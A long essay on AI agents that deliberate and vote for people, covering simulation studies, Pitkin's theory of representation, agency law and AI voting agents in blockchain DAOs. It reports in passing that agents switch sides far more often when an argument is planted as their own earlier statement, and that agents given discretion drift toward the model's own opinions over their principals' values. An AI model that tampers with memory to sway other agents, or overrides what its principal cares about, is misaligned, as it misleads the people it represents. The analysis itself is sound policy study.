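She might still learn something if she followed the discussion. Anthis and colleagues had 746 people divide a budget between AI safety priorities, before and after several kinds of discussion. When people argued with four AI agents themselves, they changed their allocations by 15.4 percentage points on average. When an agent interviewed them and argued for them, they changed their allocations by 13.9 points. The difference is small, but the people represented by an agent rated the discussion while it was going on, so they weren't absent the way a busy parent would be. The experiment also had no group that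 answered twice without a discussion, so some of the change in both cases may be ordinary inconsistency.

If she doesn't follow the discussion, her agent has to change its position when she would have changed hers. Two recent studies suggest that language models are bad at this. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, used data from America in One Room, a 2019 event where 526 American voters read balanced briefings and discussed policy. The researchers gave language models 13 facts about each voter, such as age, party and income, and asked them to answer as that person before and after reading a briefing.

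Five of the questions measured hostility to the other party on a scale from 0 to 10. The real voters became less hostile by 0.21 points, while GPT-5.1's imitations of them became more hostile by 0.50 points. The imitations by Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 became less hostile, by five to seven times as much as the real voters did. DeepSeek V3's hardly changed.

Wali and Tayyab think that the models follow a stereotype of each voter instead of reasoning from the briefing. However, when they replaced the briefings with articles on subjects such as pasta and chess, GPT-5.1 and Gemini both became 0.75 points less hostile, over three times the real voters' change. Part of the change therefore seems to come from reading anything at all. The comparison is also a little unfair to the models, because the voters talked to each other and the models only read.

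In Jang, Min and colleagues' *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), groups of six agents, three on each side of a Korean policy question, debated for three rounds. The transcripts looked like real deliberation. Agents answered each other's points more with each round, and with the main model, between 35% and 50% of them changed sides. The researchers then repeated the debates with each agent on its own, able to see only its own earlier speeches. With five of the six models, the groups' final positions were nearly the same as in the original debates, so much of the apparent persuasion didn't depend on hearing the other agents' arguments.

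The researchers also built 498 agents from the records of people surveyed for a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Among the real panel members who took a side, 57.0% wanted to finish the reactors at the start, 59.3% after reading about the issue, and 59.2% after three days of discussion. The agents' initial support for finishing ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model. After the agents debated, there was a majority for stopping construction with all six models, even though each model correctly said, when asked directly, that the real panel had recommended finishing the reactors.

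People on the panel may have changed sides in opposite directions, leaving the total stable. The organisers didn't release individual answers from the later surveys, so nobody can check whether an agent's answers changed when those of the person it was based on did, which the mother would need to know.

Her own agent would have much more information about her than the five facts that Jang and colleagues used. But an interview usually collects facts about what a person thinks now, and the earlier evidence on digital twins suggests that such facts help little in predicting how an individual will respond to something new.

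### Whether an agent may change its position

The simplest answer is that an agent should never change its position unless its principal tells it to. This is easy to arrange, since Jang and colleagues found that reminding agents of their starting position in a single line sharply reduced how much they moved from it, in every model. It also protects the principal from skilled persuaders. But if no agent can change its mind, discussion can't affect the vote, and the old man could explain about his oxygen to thirty agents without persuading any of them.

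An agent that is open to persuasion needs a standard for when to give way. One standard is whether its principal would have changed her mind in the room. This is nearly impossible to check, and it would also have the agent copy the concessions people make in meetings because they are tired, or because the other speaker is confident and they don't want a scene. The mother might have dropped her objection to the vans out of politeness, and she probably wouldn't want her agent to do the same.

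Another standard is whether the agent itself finds the argument convincing. This would let it respond to the old man, but it gives the model's own opinions more influence. Fulay and colleagues warn that agents that judge what is good for people could concentrate power in the companies that provide them, and that users should know when an agent has this freedom. An argument that happens to work on one model could also persuade the agents of every household using it, whereas a good speaker at a real meeting has to convince people one at a time.

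A better standard separates what a person cares about from what she believes. Let $w_g$ be how much the mother cares about a goal $g$, and let $b_g(o)$ be how well her agent believes an option $o$ serves that goal, from 0 to 1. The option's value to her is

$$V(o) = \sum_g w_g\, b_g(o).$$

The agent may change $b$ when it hears good evidence, but only she may change $w$. Suppose she gives her child's breathing a weight of 8 and her neighbours' needs a weight of 2.

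| | Child's breathing | Neighbours' needs | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban, before the old man speaks | 1 | 0.9 | 9.8 |
| Ban with a medical exception | 0.95 | 1 | 9.6 |
| Full ban, after he speaks | 1 | 0.2 | 8.4 |

At first the agent prefers the full ban. Once it learns what the ban would do to the old man, it prefers the exception, although the woman it represents still cares about the same things. If somebody argues instead that she worries too much about her child, the agent should not change its position.

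This leaves out part of what happens when people meet. After talking to the old man, the mother might care more about her neighbours, which would raise the weight of 2 and change her view on other questions. Her agent can't make that change, but it can bring her the old man's account and ask whether it changes her view. Facts and values are also harder to separate in practice than in a formula. "The fumes are harmless at that distance" sounds like a fact, but it includes a judgment about how much risk to a child counts as harm.

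Whoever runs the discussion can test whether an agent has changed its beliefs for a good reason. Using the method of Jang and colleagues, they can run the agent again without the other agents' arguments, and ignore its change of position if it would have changed anyway. They can also show the agent an unrelated article, like the one about pasta, and see whether its position still changes. The agent should record which argument changed its position, so that the mother can read one line about oxygen deliveries instead of the whole discussion. *Belief Engine* (2026) proposes an explicit rule for updating an agent's stance, in which every change rests on a particular argument that people can inspect. Researchers can adjust the rule to match how real people change their minds.

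The record also needs protection. Jang and colleagues showed agents an argument against their current position and varied who had supposedly made it. Fewer agents switched sides when the researchers attributed the argument to another participant than when they named no source. When they presented it as the agent's own earlier statement, between 81% and 93% switched. If agents with long memories behave the same way, tampering with an agent's memory may be the easiest way to persuade it.

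Even when agents are honest and well tested, a person can gain by sending one that won't compromise, a problem familiar from strategic delegation. Suppose the parent who wants the vans gone by 5 p.m. and the shift worker who wants deliveries until 11 p.m. both send agents that move a third of the way towards the other in each round. They converge on 8 p.m. If the shift worker tells his agent not to move, the parent's agent moves to 7 p.m., then 8.20 p.m., then about 9.13 p.m. in three rounds.

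Anthis and colleagues found a similar pattern in nearly 6,000 simulated discussions about budgets. Agents had more influence on the result if their principals told them to be less cooperative or to write longer messages. Asking them to use logical arguments instead of personal stories made no significant difference. Agents that stated their principals' preferences in numbers gained more influence when they were honest than when they exaggerated.

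A platform can limit message length and vary who speaks last, but it can't easily stop a principal from sending a stubborn agent. It shouldn't always try, because some people have good reasons not to give way. From outside, the mother's refusal to compromise on her child's breathing looks much like the shift worker's tactic.

For most decisions, I would let an agent change its position on matters of fact if it records why, and have it ask its principal about anything else. Habermolt's weekly email could include the best argument against the mother's position as well as the action she is most likely to dislike. Reading it would take her a minute, and she would still make the decision about her own values. If she doesn't reply, the agent should keep to what she last told it.

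## Authority and consent: when an agent may bind the person it represents

Suppose a council asks the 300 households on an estate to vote on an evening ban on vans, and only 30 reply. A company has built an agent that predicts perfectly how anyone would vote, so the council has it cast the other 270 votes. Nobody asked those households whether the agent could vote for them, but the result is the same as if they had all voted.

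This agent represents everybody perfectly by Jarrett and colleagues' measure, but it still has no right to vote for them. Even if a friend knows for certain that you will take a job, he can't accept it for you. Until you accept it yourself, you can change your mind, and the employer can't hold you to anything.

Somebody at the council chose what the agent should predict, and even perfect accuracy would not justify that choice. The 270 households ignored the ballot, so an agent that copied their behaviour would not have voted. This agent predicted how they would have voted if they had taken part. It could instead have predicted how they would have voted after reading a briefing or meeting the old man who needs oxygen, and the answer might have been different.

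An agent can also have permission to act for someone without accurately predicting what she wants. If the mother tells an unreliable agent to vote for her and it picks the wrong option, the vote still counts, just as it would if she had ticked the wrong box herself. She may have a complaint against the company that made the agent, but the council did nothing wrong by counting her vote.

### Pitkin's account of representation

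In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin examined what people mean when they say that one person represents another. One tradition, which she traced to Thomas Hobbes, defines a representative as someone whom others have authorised in advance to act, so that his actions bind them as if they were their own. An opposing view defines a representative as someone who must eventually answer to the people he acts for.

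Pitkin thought both views left out how a representative should act between being authorised and being held to account. For Hobbes, subjects authorise a ruler once and can't complain afterwards, whatever he does. A politician who must face the voters in five years can ignore them for the first four. In Pitkin's own account, a representative acts in the interests of people who can still judge for themselves, and stays responsive to them. He may go against their wishes, but then he owes them a good explanation.

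The council's agent fails most of these tests. The households never authorised it, they can't dismiss it, and it doesn't respond to anything they say. An assistant that a software update has given the power to vote does slightly better, since its users may have clicked "accept". But that click resembles the single, unlimited authorisation in Hobbes, and few people who accept long terms and conditions mean to give away their vote.

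Political theorists call a representative who follows instructions a delegate and one who relies on his own judgment a trustee. Burke claimed the role of trustee in Bristol. Pitkin argued that neither role amounts to representation if taken to the extreme, because someone who regularly overrides people for no good reason isn't representing them, and someone who can only repeat their orders is more like a tool.

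eBay's proxy bidder is a pure delegate, and one number is all the instruction it needs. An agent told to vote for the evening ban has no instruction about a medical exception. A trustee could support the exception, but Fulay and colleagues' experiment suggests that agents with this freedom drift towards the model's own opinions.

### When the agent should ask

Most useful agents will therefore be delegates on some questions and trustees on others. The Collective Intelligence Project contrasts buying an electric car, which may depend only on price and range, with forming a view on a climate law that affects jobs, bills, air quality and fairness. A small misunderstanding of what someone cares about does more damage in the second case, because it can affect how the agent weighs each of these issues.

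One could write the decision as a simple rule. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent would choose wrongly, $L$ what the mistake would cost its principal, and $c$ the bother of answering a question. If she can be relied on to answer correctly, the agent should ask when

$$pL > c.$$

Suppose the probability $p$ that the agent misjudges a decision is 5%, and she values the attention a question takes at £0.50. Misjudging a single parcel van would lose her at most £1, so the expected loss is at most £0.05 and the agent should act alone. Misjudging a ten-year agreement would lose her £2,000, so the expected loss is £100 and the agent should ask.

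The weakness of this rule is that the agent has to estimate $p$ itself. Digital twins predicted people worst in unfamiliar situations, which is where the estimate most needs to allow for error. It seems safer for the principal to set some limits that don't depend on the agent's confidence, such as requiring it to always ask her about sums over £20 and agreements she can't cancel.

*One Person, One Bot* (2025) argues for giving each citizen an AI delegate and letting the citizen decide how much freedom it has. Helm-Burger (2024), in *Constituency-sized AI congress?*, suggests a more cautious approach: the agents of a whole constituency debate and draft compromises, and the people then vote on the results. One reader objected that people would struggle to audit their agents, because each decision would result from a very complicated negotiation. Helm-Burger replied that people could tell their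 agents to be blunter and less strategic. His design leaves the binding decision to people, though a voter who sees only the finished compromise can do little except accept or reject it.

### Arguments for wide delegation

People already let politicians make thousands of decisions for them, and a politician knows almost nothing about most of the people she represents. Politicians also offer policies in bundles, so a voter who prefers one party on health and another on transport has to choose between them. An agent could represent the voter's view on each issue. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* presents this unbundling as a main attraction of using such agents, since nothing guarantees that parties will choose the bundle that suits everybody best.

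An agent is in some ways less accountable than a politician. A politician votes in public, rivals and journalists look for her mistakes, and her critics can all discuss the same record. If a million agents each cast one private vote, hardly anyone besides the principal has a reason to check any of them. However, a principal could dismiss her agent at any time, without waiting for an election. This helps people who look at what their agents do, but few of Habermolt's users ever made a correction.

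A stronger argument is that without an agent, a person often has no representative at all. The mother can't attend the evening meeting, and a mediocre agent that mentions her child's asthma is better for her than having no one there. Human delegates don't always participate either. *House of Stake 2.0*, an update on the governance of the blockchain network NEAR, reports that some delegates gathered substantial voting power but rarely or never voted.

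But some people don't vote because they don't mind what happens, and agents can let them outvote people who do mind. Suppose the estate's 30 voters live beside the road and support the ban by 22 to 8. The other 270 households hardly notice the vans, and their agents oppose the ban by 150 to 120. With the agents' votes included, the ban loses by 16 votes instead of winning by 14.

Defenders of delegation can fairly reply that democracies don't usually make people prove that they care, and that Australia fines people who don't turn out to vote. But an Australian voter can still hand in a blank ballot. An agent should also be able to abstain, and should do so by default when its principal has never shown any interest in the question.

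### Arguments against it

In the nineteenth century John Stuart Mill argued that taking part in public business, even on a jury or in a parish office, educates people, because they have to weigh interests other than their own. If agents do this work, people may get worse at it and at supervising the agents. Someone who hasn't thought about traffic policy for ten years will find it hard to tell whether her agent has argued well.

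The loss may be small for people whose only political activity is voting every few years. An agent could even help by handling the drainage budget so that the mother has an evening free for the traffic meeting. Much depends on what people do with the time they save, which would take years of observation to learn. Besides giving people practice, meetings would let the mother and the old man get to know each other, and he might then ring her before arranging a late delivery.

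Delegation can also leave nobody accountable. If the estate's agents vote for a disastrous road scheme, the residents can blame the software, its provider can blame the residents' instructions, and the council can say it followed the vote. Committees and political parties spread blame in much the same way, and the usual remedy is to decide in advance who is responsible for what. The provider could be responsible if an agent ignored its instructions, and the principal if she later regrets the instructions she gave.

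The most serious objection is that one provider can influence so many votes. Suppose one million people vote, 400,000 of them through agents from one company, and an update makes 5% of those agents switch from option A to option B, whether or not anyone at the company intends it. Each of these 20,000 switches takes a vote from A and gives one to B, so the margin moves by 40,000 votes, or four percentage points.

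Newspapers and parties also influence millions of votes, but their readers and supporters still fill in their own ballots, so they have a chance to resist. Freezing the agents' models before a vote and testing them on a sample of principals would reduce the danger of a faulty update, but would offer little protection against a company that wanted to deceive its testers.

A provider can also affect how much say its customers have, even when it represents their views correctly. In Anthis and colleagues' simulated budget discussions, people had more influence on the result if their agents used Claude Opus 5 than any of four other models, and less if their agents used Mistral-Large. Agents that spoke later in a round also had more influence. Giving everyone the same model would remove the differences between models but give its provider more power.

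### What people think of it

Even a well-designed agent helps only people who are willing to use it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, tested how people react when told that AI will be involved in a public discussion. They surveyed 1,850 adults in Germany in February 2025, with quotas for age, gender, region and education. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks, such as summarising arguments or keeping the discussion polite. The researchers randomly attributed three of the tasks to AI and three to human moderators.

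| | Human moderators | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to take part | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Expect a good discussion | 56.9% | 47.5% |

These percentages count answers above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. On the scale itself, AI lowered willingness by 0.30 points and expected quality by 0.29. The effect is clear but modest, so most people who would join a discussion run by humans would probably join one run by AI.

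How much people were put off depended on their attitudes to AI. For each extra point on a scale of how risky they thought AI was for society, the drop in their willingness grew by 0.13. The drop was about 0.47 points for someone one standard deviation more worried than average, and 0.13 points for someone one standard deviation less worried. People who saw more benefits in AI, used it more or thought it could have human qualities minded less. General attitudes to technology made no difference.

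Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn of a new "deliberative divide" between people who are comfortable with AI and people who aren't. If people who worry about AI don't take part, a discussion about regulating it would lose many of the people who most want regulation. Among people who had shown no interest in at least one AI-run task, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason, and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans.

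The survey respondents only read short descriptions, and some might change their minds after trying such a system. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments preferred its statements to those of human mediators. But those participants had already agreed to take part, whereas a real council has to persuade people to join with an invitation much like the descriptions in the survey.

The survey also concerns facilitation, such as an AI summarising the speech the mother gives, rather than representation, where the AI speaks for her. Some people would presumably find representation more objectionable, while others would be glad not to have to attend.

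Anthis and colleagues provide better evidence on representation because their American participants tried it. Participants took part in the two kinds of discussion described earlier, and each also gave their views to a single AI that wrote a policy alone. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated direct discussion 7.6, representation 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. They rated direct discussion and representation about equally fair.

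Anthis and colleagues say that representation closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, but that figure comes from one questionnaire. Based on their effect sizes, it closed about 58% when people compared the three processes at the end, and 40% when they rated each one while it was going on.

Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented their opinions correctly, and differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of their preference for speaking themselves. One wrote that she had "no agency in the discussion", and another that her agent "was steamrolled". As in the case of the estate, a person can find nothing wrong with what an agent said and still want to have said it herself.

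In the direct discussion, participants talked with four AI agents rather than with other people. When the researchers asked them to imagine a discussion with other humans instead, half preferred that and half preferred an agent. (In the chip-trading experiment described earlier, by contrast, far more people chose an advisor than a delegate.) About 80% were moderately or extremely worried that somebody could manipulate such a system. The participants were volunteers on a paid survey site, and the budgets they discussed were not real, so few of them had much to lose.

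In both studies, people who saw AI as more human were more willing to accept it. That should make regulators a little suspicious of high approval ratings, because a provider could raise them by giving its agent a warmer voice.

### What the law would require

The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, already treats an agent's permission to act as separate from how accurately the agent represents the principal's wishes. An agent's act binds the principal if she authorised it. It can also bind her if she led the other side to believe that she had, or if she approves it afterwards knowing the facts. Suppose the mother tells her agent to refuse anything under £5 and the agent accepts £4. If the firm knew about her limit, it can't hold her to the deal. If she had told the firm that the agent could settle the matter, and the firm had no reason to suspect a limit, she is probably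 bound.

This law was written for human agents. American courts generally treat a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, so the program's actions count as that person's more directly than a human agent's would. Nearly every state has also adopted a statute that lets automated systems form a contract even if no person looked at the terms.

A mistake can therefore be expensive. In 2017 a fault on a trading platform in Singapore led a program to sell cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The platform cancelled the trades, but Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that it had no right to. The judges asked what the programmer had known when he wrote the program, to decide whether the seller had unfairly exploited a mistake. That question will be harder to answer for a language model, whose maker never wrote down what it should do in such a case.

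Human agents are usually fiduciaries, which means that they must put the principal's interests before their own. A tool can't owe anyone a duty, but the company that provides it could. If the law treated the provider of the mother's agent as a fiduciary, it would have to:

- follow her lawful instructions and take reasonable care;
- refuse money from the delivery firm, unless she knew about it and agreed;
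- keep her £5 minimum secret and tell her about offers that matter;
- get her permission before passing the job to somebody else.

The last duty would restrict services that hand a task to a cheaper model without saying so. The duty to avoid conflicts of interest would be harder to satisfy, because a large provider will often represent both the mother and the firm. A lawyer would normally have to turn one of them away or get both to consent. A provider could keep the two sides' data apart, but it would still be selling the firm a better model to use against the mother.

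Companies that sell software don't normally owe their customers such duties, so legislators would have to impose them or providers would have to accept them by contract. Even then, people could not delegate some decisions to an AI agent. A British voter can appoint a proxy for an election, but the proxy has to be a person, and the voter can still vote herself if she does so first. There is good reason to be stricter about public elections than about van fees, because a voter could show a buyer her agent's record of its vote, which makes votes easier to sell.

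To address divided loyalty, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) call for "agent advocates" that users control, in place of agents that belong to the platforms on which people shop, talk and search. Anthis and colleagues compare such an advocate to a personal lawyer who commits to one client. To support these advocates, Kapoor and his co-authors propose capable models that platforms don't own, open technical standards, and competition rules that stop platforms from blocking outside agents.

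An independent advocate of this kind would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, which arises when the delivery firm's own app supplies the agent. It would help less against the influence of whoever trained the model, because most independent advocates may run on the same two or three models. Independence also makes it harder to find somebody to sue, since the mother may have built her advocate from a free model and a stranger's code.

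### Agents that already vote

The clearest real cases come from decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, whose members use digital tokens to vote on proposals. Turnout is often poor. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) notes that an agent could vote according to its owner's stated preferences even on a Sunday night or during the summer holidays. It also warns that owners who trust their agents too much may stop noticing when circumstances change.

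Existing and proposed agents have different amounts of freedom. According to *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026), agents on the UOMI Network cast token holders' votes under rules fixed in advance, so they are close to pure delegates. *QOC DAO* (2025) proposes nearly the opposite, with agents that would simulate groups of stakeholders and score each proposal against weighted criteria. The total score would become the decision without human review, so whoever wrote the profiles and set the weights would have most of the power. This is the same approach as the council's scheme for the estate, but with less reason to think that the predictions are right.

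Researchers have also tested agents on past votes. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes a test in which agents voted on 3,383 old proposals from eight large DAOs and mostly agreed with the human results. *DAO-AI* (2025) reports that its simulated votes matched the final outcome about 93% of the time. If members approve nearly everything put to them, an agent that always votes yes would score about as well. Matching the outcome also doesn't show that the agent would have voted correctly for any particular member.

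The DAO of the blockchain network Arbitrum lent 7 million votes to a project called Event Horizon in September 2024. The votes were for active members who couldn't afford many tokens of their own. Event Horizon reported that average turnout in its pool then rose from about 7 people to 15. If the pool followed its majority, eight of those 15 people could direct all 7 million votes.

Event Horizon then moved to AI agents. Each user would be an "emperor" with an AI "consul". She would tell the consul in general terms what she wanted, and Event Horizon said the consul would keep representing those interests "until told otherwise" and send her reports on its votes. The agents could use the borrowed votes on the DAO's ordinary proposals.

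In May 2025 L2BEAT, another participant in the DAO, objected that nobody had approved this. L2BEAT's *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* offered members three choices: accept the change and leave the agents with 7 million votes, accept it but reduce their votes to 100,000, or take all the votes back. L2BEAT thought 100,000 votes would let the experiment continue without letting the agents decide a close vote. Event Horizon supported the proposal.

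Most members who explained their votes in replies to the *[RFC] Proposal* wanted the cut to 100,000. Several liked the agents but said that such a change needed a new mandate, regardless of how the agents had voted. Each user had to authorize her agent and the DAO had to authorize the pool, and a user's consent couldn't replace the DAO's. Event Horizon's own pool backed the cut by 189 votes to 25, with three for taking everything back. A few months earlier, one member had counted 187 active agents but only 18 human voters, so agents probably cast most of the votes to reduce their own power.

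That member also asked who controlled the agents. *The mission*, another of the project's posts, concedes that the project can't be certain each agent stands for one person. It lists precautions such as blocking VPNs and watching for many agents from one internet address. These make it harder for one person to run fifty agents, but someone patient could get around them. They would also shut out some honest people who share a connection.

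One member who was sceptical of AI voting still wanted the agents to keep all 7 million votes. The DAO couldn't easily do without them because it was struggling to reach its quorum, the minimum turnout for a valid decision. A quorum is meant to show that enough members care about a decision for it to be legitimate. Agents that always vote can meet the quorum every time, even if the members pay no attention. An organisation that depends on those agents has a reason not to ask whether any members still want to be represented by them.

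According to *The mission*, the agents would go on voting "in perpetuity". A human agent's ordinary authority ends when the principal dies, but an AI agent might not learn of the death. The simplest safeguard is to let its permission to vote lapse after a year unless the principal renews it. Some busy people would forget and lose their vote, so the agent should remind them, but it shouldn't be able to renew the permission itself.
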